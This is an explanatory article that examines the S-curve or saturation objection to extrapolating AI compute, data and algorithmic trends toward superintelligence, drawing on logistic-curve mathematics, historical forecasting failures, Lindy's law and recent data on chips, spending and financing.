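# S-curve and saturation objections to extrapolating AI input trends toward superintelligence

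## The argument from straight lines on log plots, and the objection to it

The S-curve objection, or saturation objection, is a reply to a common way of forecasting artificial intelligence. Forecasters observe that the inputs to AI systems, chiefly computing power, data and better methods, have each grown by a fairly steady factor every year. They extend that growth to the point where they expect superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task. Some expect it within years. Objectors answer that no real quantity grows like that for long, and that AI's growth may flatten before it reaches the level the forecast assumes.

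### Reading the plots

On a logarithmic plot, equal distances up the vertical axis represent equal factors (10, 100, 1,000) rather than equal amounts (10, 20, 30). Each factor of ten is an order of magnitude. A quantity that grows exponentially is multiplied by the same factor every year, so it rises the same distance on the plot each year and makes a straight line. If it starts at a and is multiplied by g each year, its value after t years is y = a·g^t. Taking logarithms gives log y = log a + t·log g, a line with slope log g. A slope of half an order of magnitude a year, which comes up often in this debate, means growth by a factor of about 3.2 a year, or a doubling roughly every seven months.

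The straight line on a log plot makes this growth look slower than it is. When a quantity grows 3.2-fold a year, more than two-thirds of its current level was added in the past twelve months.

An S-curve, or sigmoid, is any curve that first accelerates and then levels off. The level it approaches is its ceiling, and the point where its growth begins to slow is its inflection point. The standard example is the logistic curve, whose percentage growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling it has reached, and whose inflection point is halfway to the ceiling. The early part of a logistic curve is also very nearly a straight line on a logarithmic plot.

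Four quantities usually go on these plots:

- **Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. OpenAI's GPT-2, a language model from 2019, took about 4×10^21 FLOP by an outside estimate, and GPT-4, from 2023, took somewhere between 8×10^24 and 4×10^25.
- **Data** is mostly text, which developers count in tokens, or word fragments. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion of them. Most of this text goes into pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for successful answers or actions.
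- **Algorithmic efficiency** is how little compute it takes to reach a given level of performance. If a new method gets to last year's level with a tenth of last year's compute, efficiency has risen tenfold.
- **Effective compute** is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. Ten times the compute, with methods three times as efficient, makes thirty times the effective compute.

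Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the slopes for compute and algorithms add to give the slope for effective compute. Half an order of magnitude a year from compute and another half from algorithms make one order of magnitude, or tenfold growth, every year.

Scaling laws link these inputs to results. They are empirical formulas that relate a model's prediction error to compute, data and model size, and they are why people expect more effective compute to improve results predictably.

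### Aschenbrenner's version

The best-known form of the extrapolation comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team. He released a book-sized manuscript, "Situational Awareness", on 4 June 2024 (Kannegieter, 2024). Kannegieter's paper, *AI Timelines and National Security*, questions the manuscript's assumptions. In the first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 is "strikingly plausible". By AGI he means a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

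He begins with rates. Training compute for leading systems had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year for a decade and a half. Algorithmic efficiency had grown at about the same rate in image recognition between 2012 and 2021, and apparently in language modelling too, though with wider error bars. He then adds up the orders of magnitude for the four years before GPT-4 and the four years after it:

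| Orders of magnitude gained | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 very likely, 3 plausible |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess 5 |

The total of five orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000, is slightly generous. Four years at the two trend rates give four orders of magnitude, and his best guess reaches five only with the "plausible" figure for compute rather than the "very likely" one.

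Next he maps effective compute onto ability. He compares GPT-2 roughly to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. If about five orders of magnitude took models from preschooler to high-schooler, he argues, another five should produce a similar gain, to around the level of a PhD or an expert in the field. He also describes a third source of progress, "unhobbling", which means changes that let a finished model use abilities it already has, such as letting it reason step by step or giving it tools. He leaves unhobbling out of the sum because it is hard to express as compute, but he thinks it is about as large as the other two. His evidence includes results on a set of agent tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates models. The basic GPT-4 model completed 5% of the tasks, the version OpenAI released completed 20%, and the same model with better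 post-training and tools completed nearly 40%.

Mapping model performance to school years is the least rigorous step, and Aschenbrenner himself calls the comparison with children imperfect. A scaling law predicts error at guessing text, and no formula converts that error into school years. The forum essay *Scaling Laws and Likely Limits to AI* treats the choice of metric as a basic difficulty for both sides, because whether a trend seems to continue depends on what one plots. METR has since given forecasters a more concrete metric, the time horizon, which measures how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes with a stated probability.

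The last step, from expert to superintelligence, relies on a feedback loop rather than a straight line. Aschenbrenner (2024) argues that once models can do AI research, hundreds of millions of copies could compress a decade of algorithmic progress, five or more orders of magnitude, into a single year. The ordinary trends therefore only have to continue until models are competent AI researchers. An objector must show either that the trends level off before that point or that the feedback loop peters out.

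Later writers have kept this structure and updated the numbers. *Addressing Objections to the Intelligence Explosion*, a forum essay, puts training compute growth at about fivefold a year. It gives roughly 60% odds to explosive AI-driven economic growth, mainly because such growth follows if present trends continue at anything like their current rates.

### What Aschenbrenner conceded

The extrapolation's most prominent advocate expected the lines to flatten. In an addendum to the chapter, he wrote that the field was "reaping one-time gains this decade" and that progress would be slow and difficult after the early 2030s.

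He expected growth in spending to slow. Spending on a single model had risen from $1 million, which once seemed outrageous, towards clusters costing $100 billion or even $1 trillion by 2030. After that, it can grow little faster than the economy, which grows about 2% a year. AI chips had outpaced Moore's law, the long-running trend of exponential improvement in semiconductors, because designers moved from general-purpose to specialised processors and from high-precision to low-precision arithmetic, changes they can make only once. He also expected algorithmic research to slow once most of the suitable talent works on AI, though he was least sure of this. He took the limited supply of text seriously too, writing that without some new technique, pretraining on scraped internet data would plateau whatever the investment.

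He expected about ten orders of magnitude of effective compute over the decade, compared with 1 to 1.5 per decade from Moore's law in its best years. Nobody knows how many orders of magnitude AGI needs. But he concluded that if the field is passing through most of the reachable ones now, AGI will probably either come soon or take a long time, with the most likely year around the end of this decade. An S-curve in the inputs is therefore part of his case for short timelines, so pointing out that the curve will bend does not by itself refute that case.

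### The objection as three claims

In slogan form the objection runs "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids". To count against superintelligence within years, it has to assert three things:

1. The growth of the inputs must bend.
2. It will bend before AI reaches the level that superintelligence requires.
3. Nothing will take the place of the inputs and methods that have run out.

The first claim is close to certain, as simple arithmetic shows. If the cost of a $100 billion cluster rose by half an order of magnitude a year, it would reach $100 trillion in six years, which is close to the world's annual output. Aschenbrenner accepts the claim, as do the objection's sharpest critics. The remaining question, as Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* (2025) puts it, is how many doublings are left before AI meets a limit, whether in power and water, money, or public patience.

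The second claim compares the orders of magnitude still available with those still needed, and nobody has a firm estimate of either. Hartmann (2023), in *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, is unusual in saying where the ceiling lies. He expects growth to flatten at around the present level of human knowledge, "give or take a magnitude", because models learn from what humans have written and new knowledge has to come from slow experiments in the real world. His upper limit is something like a very intelligent person who has all of human knowledge in their head. A commenter under the post agrees that progress will look like a sigmoid but expects it to level off far above human level. The commenter argues that better learning methods must be possible, since human brains learn from much less data than language models do, and that brains have limits machines don't, such as slow neurons and a skull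 that has to fit through a birth canal. Hartmann answers that evolution may have done much of the brain's training in advance. They agree on the shape of the curve, but neither can derive its height from the growth so far.

Hartmann also argues that a single binding constraint is enough to end exponential growth, so anyone who predicts an explosion has to deny every possible constraint. That would be right if the inputs could not substitute for one another. If better algorithms can make up for scarce data, or generated data for scarce text, running out of one input slows overall growth much less. Whether they can is the subject of the third claim, which denies that a successor method will arrive. A successor method is a new technique that continues a trend after the earlier one has reached its limit.

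The objection holds only if all three claims are true. Someone who accepts the first, gives the second a 70% chance, and gives the third a 70% chance if the second is true should put the chance of all three at about 49%. That would be enough to seriously doubt a forecast of superintelligence by some near date, but not enough to dismiss it. A more modest objection requires only that the trend bends early enough, and its successor arrives late enough, to delay superintelligence by a decade or so.

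### Three ways to run out

People who talk about AI "hitting a wall" often run together separate kinds of saturation.

Growth in an input can slow because its supply runs short, even if each further unit would have been as useful as the last. Human text, money and electricity are all limited.

The gain from each additional unit of input can also shrink while supply stays plentiful. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, the philosopher Toby Ord discusses a chart from OpenAI's release of its o1 model. The chart shows accuracy on a mathematics contest rising smoothly with compute, but the compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the compute used. Suppose a test score rises five points for every tenfold increase in effective compute. While effective compute grows tenfold a year, the score rises five points a year. If growth slows to a doubling each year, the score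 rises only about one and a half points a year. Anyone watching only the score would see a plateau forming, even though the relationship between compute and score hasn't changed.

Finally, a method can run out of room for improvement. Hartmann's example is sorting a list. The biggest gain came between BubbleSort in 1956 and QuickSort in 1959, though programmers were still finding slightly better methods in 2002. More computers would not have restored the early rate of improvement. Switching to a different method sometimes does, as it did for aircraft speeds when jets replaced propellers.

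A shortage of text is evidence about supply, but flattening benchmark scores might reflect any of the three, or only that models are already close to full marks.

### Who holds which view

"AI scaling myths", a June 2024 essay by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, is subtitled "Scaling will run out. The question is when." They see virtually no chance that scaling alone will produce AGI, because scaling laws cover prediction error and no comparable law governs which new abilities appear. Six months later, after a run of news reports had shaken the industry's confidence in ever-larger models, Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor acknowledged that scaling might have reached its limit or might only have met a temporary obstacle. The science-fiction writer Ramez Naam instead disputes the feedback loop in which AI improves itself. *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* argues that designing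 intelligence probably gets harder faster than intelligence grows, so each round of self-improvement gains less than the one before and the process levels off.

Others don't pick a side. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, the security researcher Carlini (2025) would not be surprised if language models outperformed human experts at most economically useful cognitive work within three to five years, or if the next five years brought only normal improvement. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, think such disputes are mainly about how technological change unfolds, and much less about the technology in question. That fits the second and third claims fairly well, since people who agree on all the data on AI so far can still disagree about both.

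Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the most direct replies. He answers the third claim in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), arguing that a successor method could come soon and would probably continue from where the old one stopped, because the laboratories already have other ideas and the computers to test them. He answers the second in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, from the same month. He agrees that every exponential trend eventually slows, but argues that this doesn't show when. He thinks someone who expects the trend to stop short of a particular level should either produce a model of what will stop it or explain why they don't expect it to continue for about as long as it has already lasted.

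## Why early data do not show where an S-curve will bend

Fitting an S-curve to the data so far and reading off its ceiling has a poor record as a forecasting method, so it is a weak test of the objection's second claim, that growth will bend too early for superintelligence. The equation of the logistic curve explains most of this poor record.

### The logistic equation

Pierre-François Verhulst, a Belgian mathematician, gave the logistic curve its name in 1845 and proposed it as a law of population growth. Its equation is

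y' = k·y·(1 − y/L)

Here y is the current size of the quantity, y' is how fast it is growing, and L is the ceiling. The proportional growth rate would be k if there were no ceiling. The bracket is the fraction of the ceiling that remains unused. While y is much smaller than L, the bracket is nearly 1 and the equation reduces to y' = k·y, which is exponential growth. When y reaches L, the bracket is zero and growth stops.

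Verhulst had no data that singled out the logistic equation from other formulas for slowing growth. He wrote that one could make infinitely many assumptions about how growth falls off, and he chose the simplest (translated in Shulman, 1997, *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation*).

Dividing both sides by y gives y'/y = k·(1 − y/L). The left-hand side is the slope of the curve when the natural logarithm of y is plotted against time. This slope starts at k and has fallen by only 1% when y reaches 1% of the ceiling, a change too small to see and hard to measure.

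Suppose a quantity starts out growing fourfold a year, so that k is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39:

| Share of ceiling reached | Current growth, as a yearly factor | Years until half the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.99 | 5.0 |
| 1% | 3.94 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 3.48 | 1.6 |
| 25% | 2.83 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0 |

On a logistic curve, the ratio of used to unused ceiling, y/(L − y), grows exponentially at the same rate k all the way up. The times in the last column follow from this. The ratio is 1/99 at 1% of the ceiling and 1 at half the ceiling, so it has to grow 99-fold. At fourfold a year, that takes log 99 / log 4, or 3.3 years. From 10% of the ceiling, it has to grow only ninefold, which takes 1.6 years.

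So a trend can look straight a little over three years before its inflection point. The bend is hard to see even at the inflection point. A straight line extended from the 1% mark would then be at 99% of the ceiling, while the real quantity is at 50%. This twofold gap is 0.3 orders of magnitude, on a plot that may span ten. It is smaller than the uncertainty about a single model, since outside estimates of the compute that went into GPT-4 differ by a factor of five. Plotting many models averages out some of that noise, but the bend becomes obvious only after the inflection point. The line is about five times the real quantity one year later, and about seventeen times after two years.

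Early data can at least rule out a simple logistic curve. In a 1925 address that Shulman reprints in part, the statistician Udny Yule pointed out that proportional growth on a logistic curve falls from the start. If a quantity's proportional growth rate is steadily rising, the quantity is either on some other curve or passing from one S-curve to another.

### What a fit can recover

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, show that the problem goes well beyond the logistic curve. They replace Verhulst's bracket with a general damping function H(y), which can be any function that starts at 1 and declines to 0 at the ceiling:

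y' = k·H(y)·y

Early data show the growth rate, k, but very little about H, because H has barely moved from 1. H determines both the inflection point and the ceiling. After the inflection point, new data determine the ceiling but add little about the original growth rate.

Early data can fail to reveal the ceiling even when they contain no noise. In one of the paper's examples, H stays at exactly 1 until the quantity reaches half its ceiling, then falls in a straight line to 0. (In symbols, H is the smaller of 1 and 2 − 2y/L.) The paper plots the curves for ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, and all four follow the same exponential until each reaches half of its own ceiling. A forecaster with infinitely many perfect measurements from before any of the curves bends could not tell which one they were on.

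A true logistic curve is easier to extrapolate, since three perfect measurements determine it. But real measurements have errors, and there is usually no reason to think the process is exactly logistic. If someone fits a logistic curve anyway, the ceiling they get may come almost entirely from the assumed shape rather than the data. Sandberg and colleagues call the result "spurious certainty". They also draw curves that follow the same path up to the inflection point and then level off at different heights. So even a forecaster who has seen the inflection point can't double the level there to get the ceiling, unless they know the curve is symmetrical.

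They simulated an epidemic and fitted a logistic curve to the cumulative cases at successive dates. Until the real inflection point arrived around day 20, each fit put the inflection point close to the date of the forecast. Anyone relying on these fits would have repeatedly predicted that the epidemic was just about to slow. The bias in the estimated ceiling is equivalent, because early fits tend to put the ceiling at about twice the current level, and a logistic curve's inflection point is at half its ceiling.

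In another simulation, two epidemics each had a minority group of 10% of the population and a majority group of 90%, but the groups' immunity and incubation periods differed between the epidemics. Case numbers matched for 18 days and then diverged sharply. New technologies can behave similarly, because early sales come entirely from enthusiasts, while the ceiling on sales depends on everyone else.

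They also tested how accurately a forecaster who already knows that a curve is logistic can estimate its ceiling. They sampled a logistic curve with a growth rate (k) of 1 and a ceiling of 1 at five evenly spaced times before the inflection point, and added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. Then they estimated the ceiling by Bayesian updating, and repeated the exercise 500 times with fresh errors. The estimated ceiling averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when they supplied the true rate, which is about three times closer to the true ceiling.

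Those averages are fairly accurate, but the test was easy. The procedure started from the assumption that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, and the average of that range is 1, the correct value. Someone forecasting AI has no such range to start from and may be unsure of the ceiling by several orders of magnitude. Sandberg and colleagues also note that an estimate from any single run would be much less certain than the average of 500 runs.

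### The record of such forecasts

The best-documented failure began as a success. In 1920 the biologist Raymond Pearl and the statistician Lowell Reed, who had rediscovered Verhulst's curve independently, fitted it to the US census counts from 1790 to 1910. The fit was excellent and gave a ceiling of 197.27 million people. Twenty years later Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, compared the forecast with three new censuses and fitted a second curve that included them. The later counts in this table come from Iowa State University's *Decennial Census Population Counts for States*:

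| US population, millions | 1920 curve | 1940 refit | Census count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 107.4 | | 105.7 |
| 1930 | 122.4 | | 122.8 |
| 1940 | 136.3 | | 131.4 |
| 1980 | 174.9 | 166.3 | 226.5 |
| 2000 | 184.7 | 174.3 | 281.4 |
| 2020 | 190.3 | 178.8 | 331.4 |

The forecast was never off by more than 4% in its first two decades, but by 2020 it was 43% too low. The later counts include Alaska and Hawaii, which the forecast left out, but those states are far too small to explain the gap. The US population passed 200 million in 1968, according to Nautilus' *Will the Earth Ever Fill Up*. Pearl also estimated a limit of 2 billion for the world, which humanity had exceeded by 1930.

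The US case matches the simulations in two ways. The 1920 curve puts the inflection point in about 1914, four years after the last census that Pearl and Reed had used. The refit matched all the censuses up to 1940 more closely than the original did, but it lowered the ceiling to 184 million, which made the long-range forecast worse. Pearl and Reed had always said that the curve would hold only if the circumstances of growth did not change seriously. That condition was reasonable, but it means that a forecaster can't say much about the ceiling without knowing whether circumstances will change.

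Oil production should have been an easier case, since oil is finite and the data are plentiful. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Sandberg and colleagues plot the predictions that followed, which repeatedly placed the peak in the near future while production kept rising. Forecasts of COVID-19 also predicted a levelling-off too early. In July 2020 Peipei Wang and colleagues used a logistic model, with some machine learning, to predict about 14 million infections worldwide. A little over a year later, the count was already at least ten times that.

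Alexander adds more cases on Astral Codex Ten. As birth rates fell in one country after another, the United Nations kept projecting that the decline was about to level off, but the rates kept falling at the same pace. He also cites projections of solar power, which he attributes to a "World Energy Organization" but which come from the International Energy Agency's (IEA) annual *World Energy Outlook*. Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, plotted successive editions against what happened. He found that every edition since 2002 had assumed that the solar sector would barely grow or would even shrink, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth* (2017). The main scenario in the 2018 edition still had annual installations falling to 90 gigawatts by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar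 PV* (2018). Alexander's remaining example is an S-curve that a team at Wharton fitted to METR's time-horizon data, and that new models soon exceeded.

These examples show that people often call the bend too early, but they can't show how often, because Alexander chose them for being embarrassing and nobody has counted the forecasts of a slowdown that came true. He concedes that the birth rate in South Korea may have levelled off last year. The IEA cases are also weaker evidence about curve fitting than they look, because the agency based its scenarios on government policies, not on a fitted S-curve. A review of every *Outlook* from 1993 to 2022, which pv magazine also covered, found that the agency's projections of total energy demand had been largely accurate. Its large errors were in renewables, especially solar.

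### Assuming that a trend lasts as long again

A forecaster who can't locate the bend from a fit and knows nothing else about the process still needs a default. Alexander uses Lindy's law, the rule that a trend will last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019, so it was seven years old when he wrote in May 2026. Under that rule, the trend would last another seven years, with a 22% chance of ending within two.

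The 22% comes from the formula a/t, which gives the chance that something that has already lasted for a time a will have a total lifetime longer than t. A seven-year-old trend therefore has a 7/9 chance of lasting beyond nine years, and the chance that it ends before then is 1 − 7/9 = 2/9, or about 22%.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott derived the same formula in a different way. He visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and reasoned that nothing was special about the timing of his visit, so he had a 50% chance of being in the middle half of the Wall's lifetime. That implied a 50% chance that the Wall would stand for between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years after his visit.

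Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, gives a better argument for the rule. He assumes that each year carries the same unknown chance of ending the trend, and that every value from zero up to some maximum is equally likely. Each year the trend survives is then evidence that the chance is low, and averaging over the possible values gives odds of survival very close to a/t. The trend doesn't have to be getting any sturdier for this to hold, because the observer is only learning that it was never very fragile.

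The seven further years are a median, though Alexander describes them as an average. The mean under this formula is infinite, because the chance of a very long life shrinks so slowly that a seven-year-old trend has one chance in ten of reaching age 70 and one in a hundred of reaching 700. A forecaster could instead require the mean remaining life to equal the current age. Ord shows that the chance of surviving from age a to age t is then (a/t)². Both rules are called Lindy's law, but they can't both be right, because they give different odds. The chance that a seven-year-old trend ends within two years is 22% under the first rule and 40% under the second, which also gives the trend even odds of ending within three.

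The choice of starting date matters even more. Counted from its beginning, Aschenbrenner's trend in training compute was about 15 years old when he wrote in 2024 and is about 17 years old in 2026, which lowers the chance of its ending within two years to about 11%. Someone who thinks recent progress depends mainly on reinforcement learning for reasoning might count from OpenAI's o1 model in late 2024. That trend was about 20 months old in May 2026, which puts the chance at about 55%. Each starting date is defensible, and the formula gives no basis for choosing between them.

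"Ends" is also ambiguous. Alexander applies the rule to the time until a trend changes shape, and a trend can change shape by speeding up. His 22% therefore covers acceleration as well as saturation, so by this reasoning the chance of a slowdown is below 22%.

The physicist Carlton Caves objects to the whole method in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008). He accepts that a random visitor is equally likely to arrive at any point in a thing's lifetime. But once the visitor learns the thing's age, their forecast depends on what they already believed about how long such things last, and the randomness of the visit adds nothing. Gott's formula is right only for someone with no prior idea of their typical lifespan. Applied to a 60-year-old, it gives a 50% chance of living to 120. Caves once offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of six elderly dogs, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour,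 that the dog would not live to twice its current age. Gott declined, and Caves would have won all six bets.

Ord's most damaging result for applying the Lindy effect to AI inputs may be that the effect disappears if the yearly risk of ending rises exponentially, which is why it fails for people. It still holds if the risk rises no faster than a power of time. Exponential growth towards a fixed limit could easily produce an exponentially rising risk. If each additional dollar or megawatt has about the same chance of hitting the limit, and a company uses four times as many each year, then the yearly risk also grows about fourfold.

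Sandberg and colleagues point out another difficulty with this reasoning from ignorance, which is that one can also apply it to the height of the curve instead of its duration. Someone who knows only that the ceiling is above the current level would guess, by the same formula, that it is about twice that level. At fourfold growth a year, the extrapolated trend would reach that ceiling in six months, whereas applying the formula to duration gives seven more years. Sandberg and colleagues distrust the guess about height because real ceilings have often turned out to be far more than twice the level at the time of the estimate. A quantity on an S-curve also spends most of its history close to zero or close to the ceiling, so halfway up is one of the least likely places to find it. They think Gott's principle can legitimately estimate the date of an inflection point if the starting date is known,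 but they advise caution and cite Caves's critique.

Alexander would probably accept much of this. He offers the rule only as a fallback and admits that he doesn't know what its underlying distribution would mean for AI. The rule works as a reply to someone who insists that the trend is about to break, but it doesn't justify insisting that the trend will hold. By Alexander's own figures, the trend has a 36% chance of changing by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2033.

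### Knowing the process

Sandberg and colleagues first suggest that people stop forecasting with fitted S-curves. They admit that this is impractical for businesses and governments, which have to make decisions before the evidence is in. Failing that, they recommend learning as much as possible about the process that produces the curve.

The most useful information for a forecaster is evidence of the ceiling that doesn't come from the curve itself. For example, a disease can't infect more people than there are, and epidemiologists can often lower that limit if they know how many people each patient infects. Other researchers have proposed that predictions become reliable once a quantity passes a third of its ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues would trust that rule only where independent evidence fixes the ceiling, because otherwise the threshold depends on a guess. Without such evidence, they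 suggest treating the fitted ceiling as a lower bound, except in processes that are strongly damped from early on, where the fit is more likely to be too high. The forecaster Theodore Modis recommends fitting the curve several times with different weights on the data and keeping the highest ceiling.

Alexander also prefers knowledge of the process, where it is available, to fitting a curve to past records. His example is the airspeed record, which has stood at about 3,500 km/h. An engineer could have worked out roughly where the last type of engine would reach its limit, and an economist could have predicted that no government would pay for the next type.

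An estimate of the ceiling doesn't have to be precise, because when growth is exponential, even a large error in the estimate moves the predicted date of the bend only a little. If training compute grows at the trend rate of half an order of magnitude a year, an analyst whose estimate of its limit is ten times too low will predict the bend about two years too early. A curve fitted to early data can easily miss by more than that. Analysts can make estimates of this kind for the money, chips and electricity available for training, and for the stock of human text. They have much less to go on in judging how far algorithms can still improve, and nobody has a settled explanation of why scaling laws hold.

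## Computing power: money, chips and electricity

The compute in a training run is the product of four factors:

training compute = spending on hardware × computing power per dollar × share of the hardware used for the run × length of the run

Their growth rates multiply too. If spending doubles in a year and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power, compute grows 2.8-fold if the other two factors stay the same.

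### Which factors can keep growing

The leading labs' share of the world's AI computing power can't go above 100%. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, publishes most of the available measurements. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers together used less than half. That left the leading labs room to grow faster than the world's supply. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the global stock tripled in 2025. If two labs started with a combined share of 20% and that share grew by a third every year, they would have 40% in about two and a half years and 80% within five. After that, they could grow little faster than the world's supply of chips.

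Training runs can't keep getting longer either. Epoch AI finds that their length has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that longer runs supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. A developer who wants a model by a certain date can start now, or wait and train for less time with better chips and algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length T does useful work in proportion to T·e^(−gT), which is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch's median estimates are that hardware improves 1.35-fold a year per dollar and algorithms threefold, which makes g about 1.4 and the best run length about 8.6 months. If the trend continues, the leading runs will reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer, training compute that had been growing fivefold a year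 would grow about 3.6-fold a year, unless developers added chips faster.

Computing power per dollar can keep compounding as long as engineers find improvements, but most estimates put its growth at only 1.3 to 1.4-fold a year. Spending has recently grown faster than any of the other three, but it can't outgrow the economy indefinitely. AI investment is already close to 1% of world output, and at its recent growth rate of about 70% a year it would reach 10% in a little over four years.

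### Six quantities that grow at different rates

People often quote the growth of one kind of compute as if it were another. The figures in this table come from Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, from Epoch AI's *AI data centers* and from the institute's databases:

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2023 | about 6-fold |
| | since 2024 | about 2.5-fold |
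| Installed stock (all AI chips sold so far) | latest year | 2.6-fold |
| Computing power of the largest data center | since August 2024 | 3.3-fold |
| Electrical capacity of the largest data center | since mid-2024 | 2.3-fold |
| Training compute of leading language models | since 2020 | about 5-fold |
| Capacity to run AI agents | latest year | 4.6-fold |

The stock of AI computing power includes every chip sold so far, so its growth lags behind growth in sales, and the 2023 surge in sales kept it growing faster than current sales for some time. Epoch AI estimated that the stock had grown about 3.3-fold a year on average since 2022, and the rate has since fallen to 2.6-fold. Analysts measure the stock in H100 equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip that became the industry's standard. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported the 15 million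 total in January 2026, and Epoch estimates that all chips sold by the end of 2025 amount to about 20 million H100 equivalents.

Training compute has grown faster than the stock of chips because the leading labs took a larger share of the chips and ran them for longer. It is the least certain figure for recent models because Epoch has little data on closed models released since early 2025. The largest run Epoch knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP.

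Capacity to run agents measures how much work trained models can do, not how large a model anyone can train. It grew nearly twice as much as raw computing power, so newer chips must have improved more at running agents than at plain arithmetic.

### Bend, or the end of a surge?

Annual growth in chip sales, measured in computing power, fell from sixfold to 2.5-fold, but this is weak evidence of an S-curve because the sixfold figure came from one unusual year. According to Epoch AI, the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for computing power just as Nvidia's H100 came onto the market. Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023, then grew about 70% a year. If spending grows 1.7-fold a year and a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much computing power each year, sales of computing power should grow about 2.3-fold a year, which is close to what Epoch measures.

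Sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year on average since 2024, faster than a logistic curve with early growth of sixfold a year would predict. On that curve, sales would be about halfway to their ceiling by the time growth had fallen to 2.5-fold, and they would then grow only about 1.7-fold the next year and 1.1-fold the year after.

Epoch sees some evidence of a further slowdown within that period, but says it is "not statistically significant" and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter, while the computing power of Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. With about ten quarters of data, only a large slowdown would be statistically significant, so a mild one could be under way undetected. But the end of a surge explains the fall from sixfold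 to 2.5-fold better than saturation does.

Researchers have reported a slowdown before. In February 2022, Epoch AI reported slower growth in the training compute of large models, and in 2023 Lohn used Epoch's data and found that growth had slowed after about 2017. Epoch now estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Part of the difference comes from a new definition of a leading model, which shows how much these trends depend on which models are counted.

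### Money

Until recently, the largest buyers of chips could pay for them from their own earnings. Epoch AI found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle grew about 70% a year from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, while cash from their operations grew about 23% a year. If those trends continued, capital spending would exceed cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026.

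Investment overtook operating cash flow at about that time or slightly earlier. Advisor Perspectives (2026) dates the crossing to the second quarter. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, which means they had crossed by then. Epoch's trends implied that Alphabet would cross in early 2027 and Meta in the third quarter of that year, although a regulatory fine and a large inventory bill contributed to Alphabet's negative figure. Over twelve months, the combined free cash flow of those three companies and Microsoft fell from $209 billion to $62 billion.

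These companies can keep spending after they run out of spare cash. They remain very profitable because the cost of a data center is deducted from profit gradually, over the years it is in use. But they now need lenders and shareholders to agree to provide the money. Veiga (2026), in *AI stock slump raises the question if investors are just taking profits*, reported that Alphabet announced an $80 billion share sale in June and Amazon sold $54 billion of bonds in March.

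Investors were still willing to lend in the summer of 2026. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the data centers and chips that Anthropic had arranged to lease. When Anthropic announced the programme, its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Its suppliers made the borrowing possible by guaranteeing much of the debt. Investors charged 5.75% interest on the largest part, which Broadcom backed, and 8.5% on a smaller part that lacked Broadcom's backing and would be repaid last. Epoch concluded in August that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading labs.

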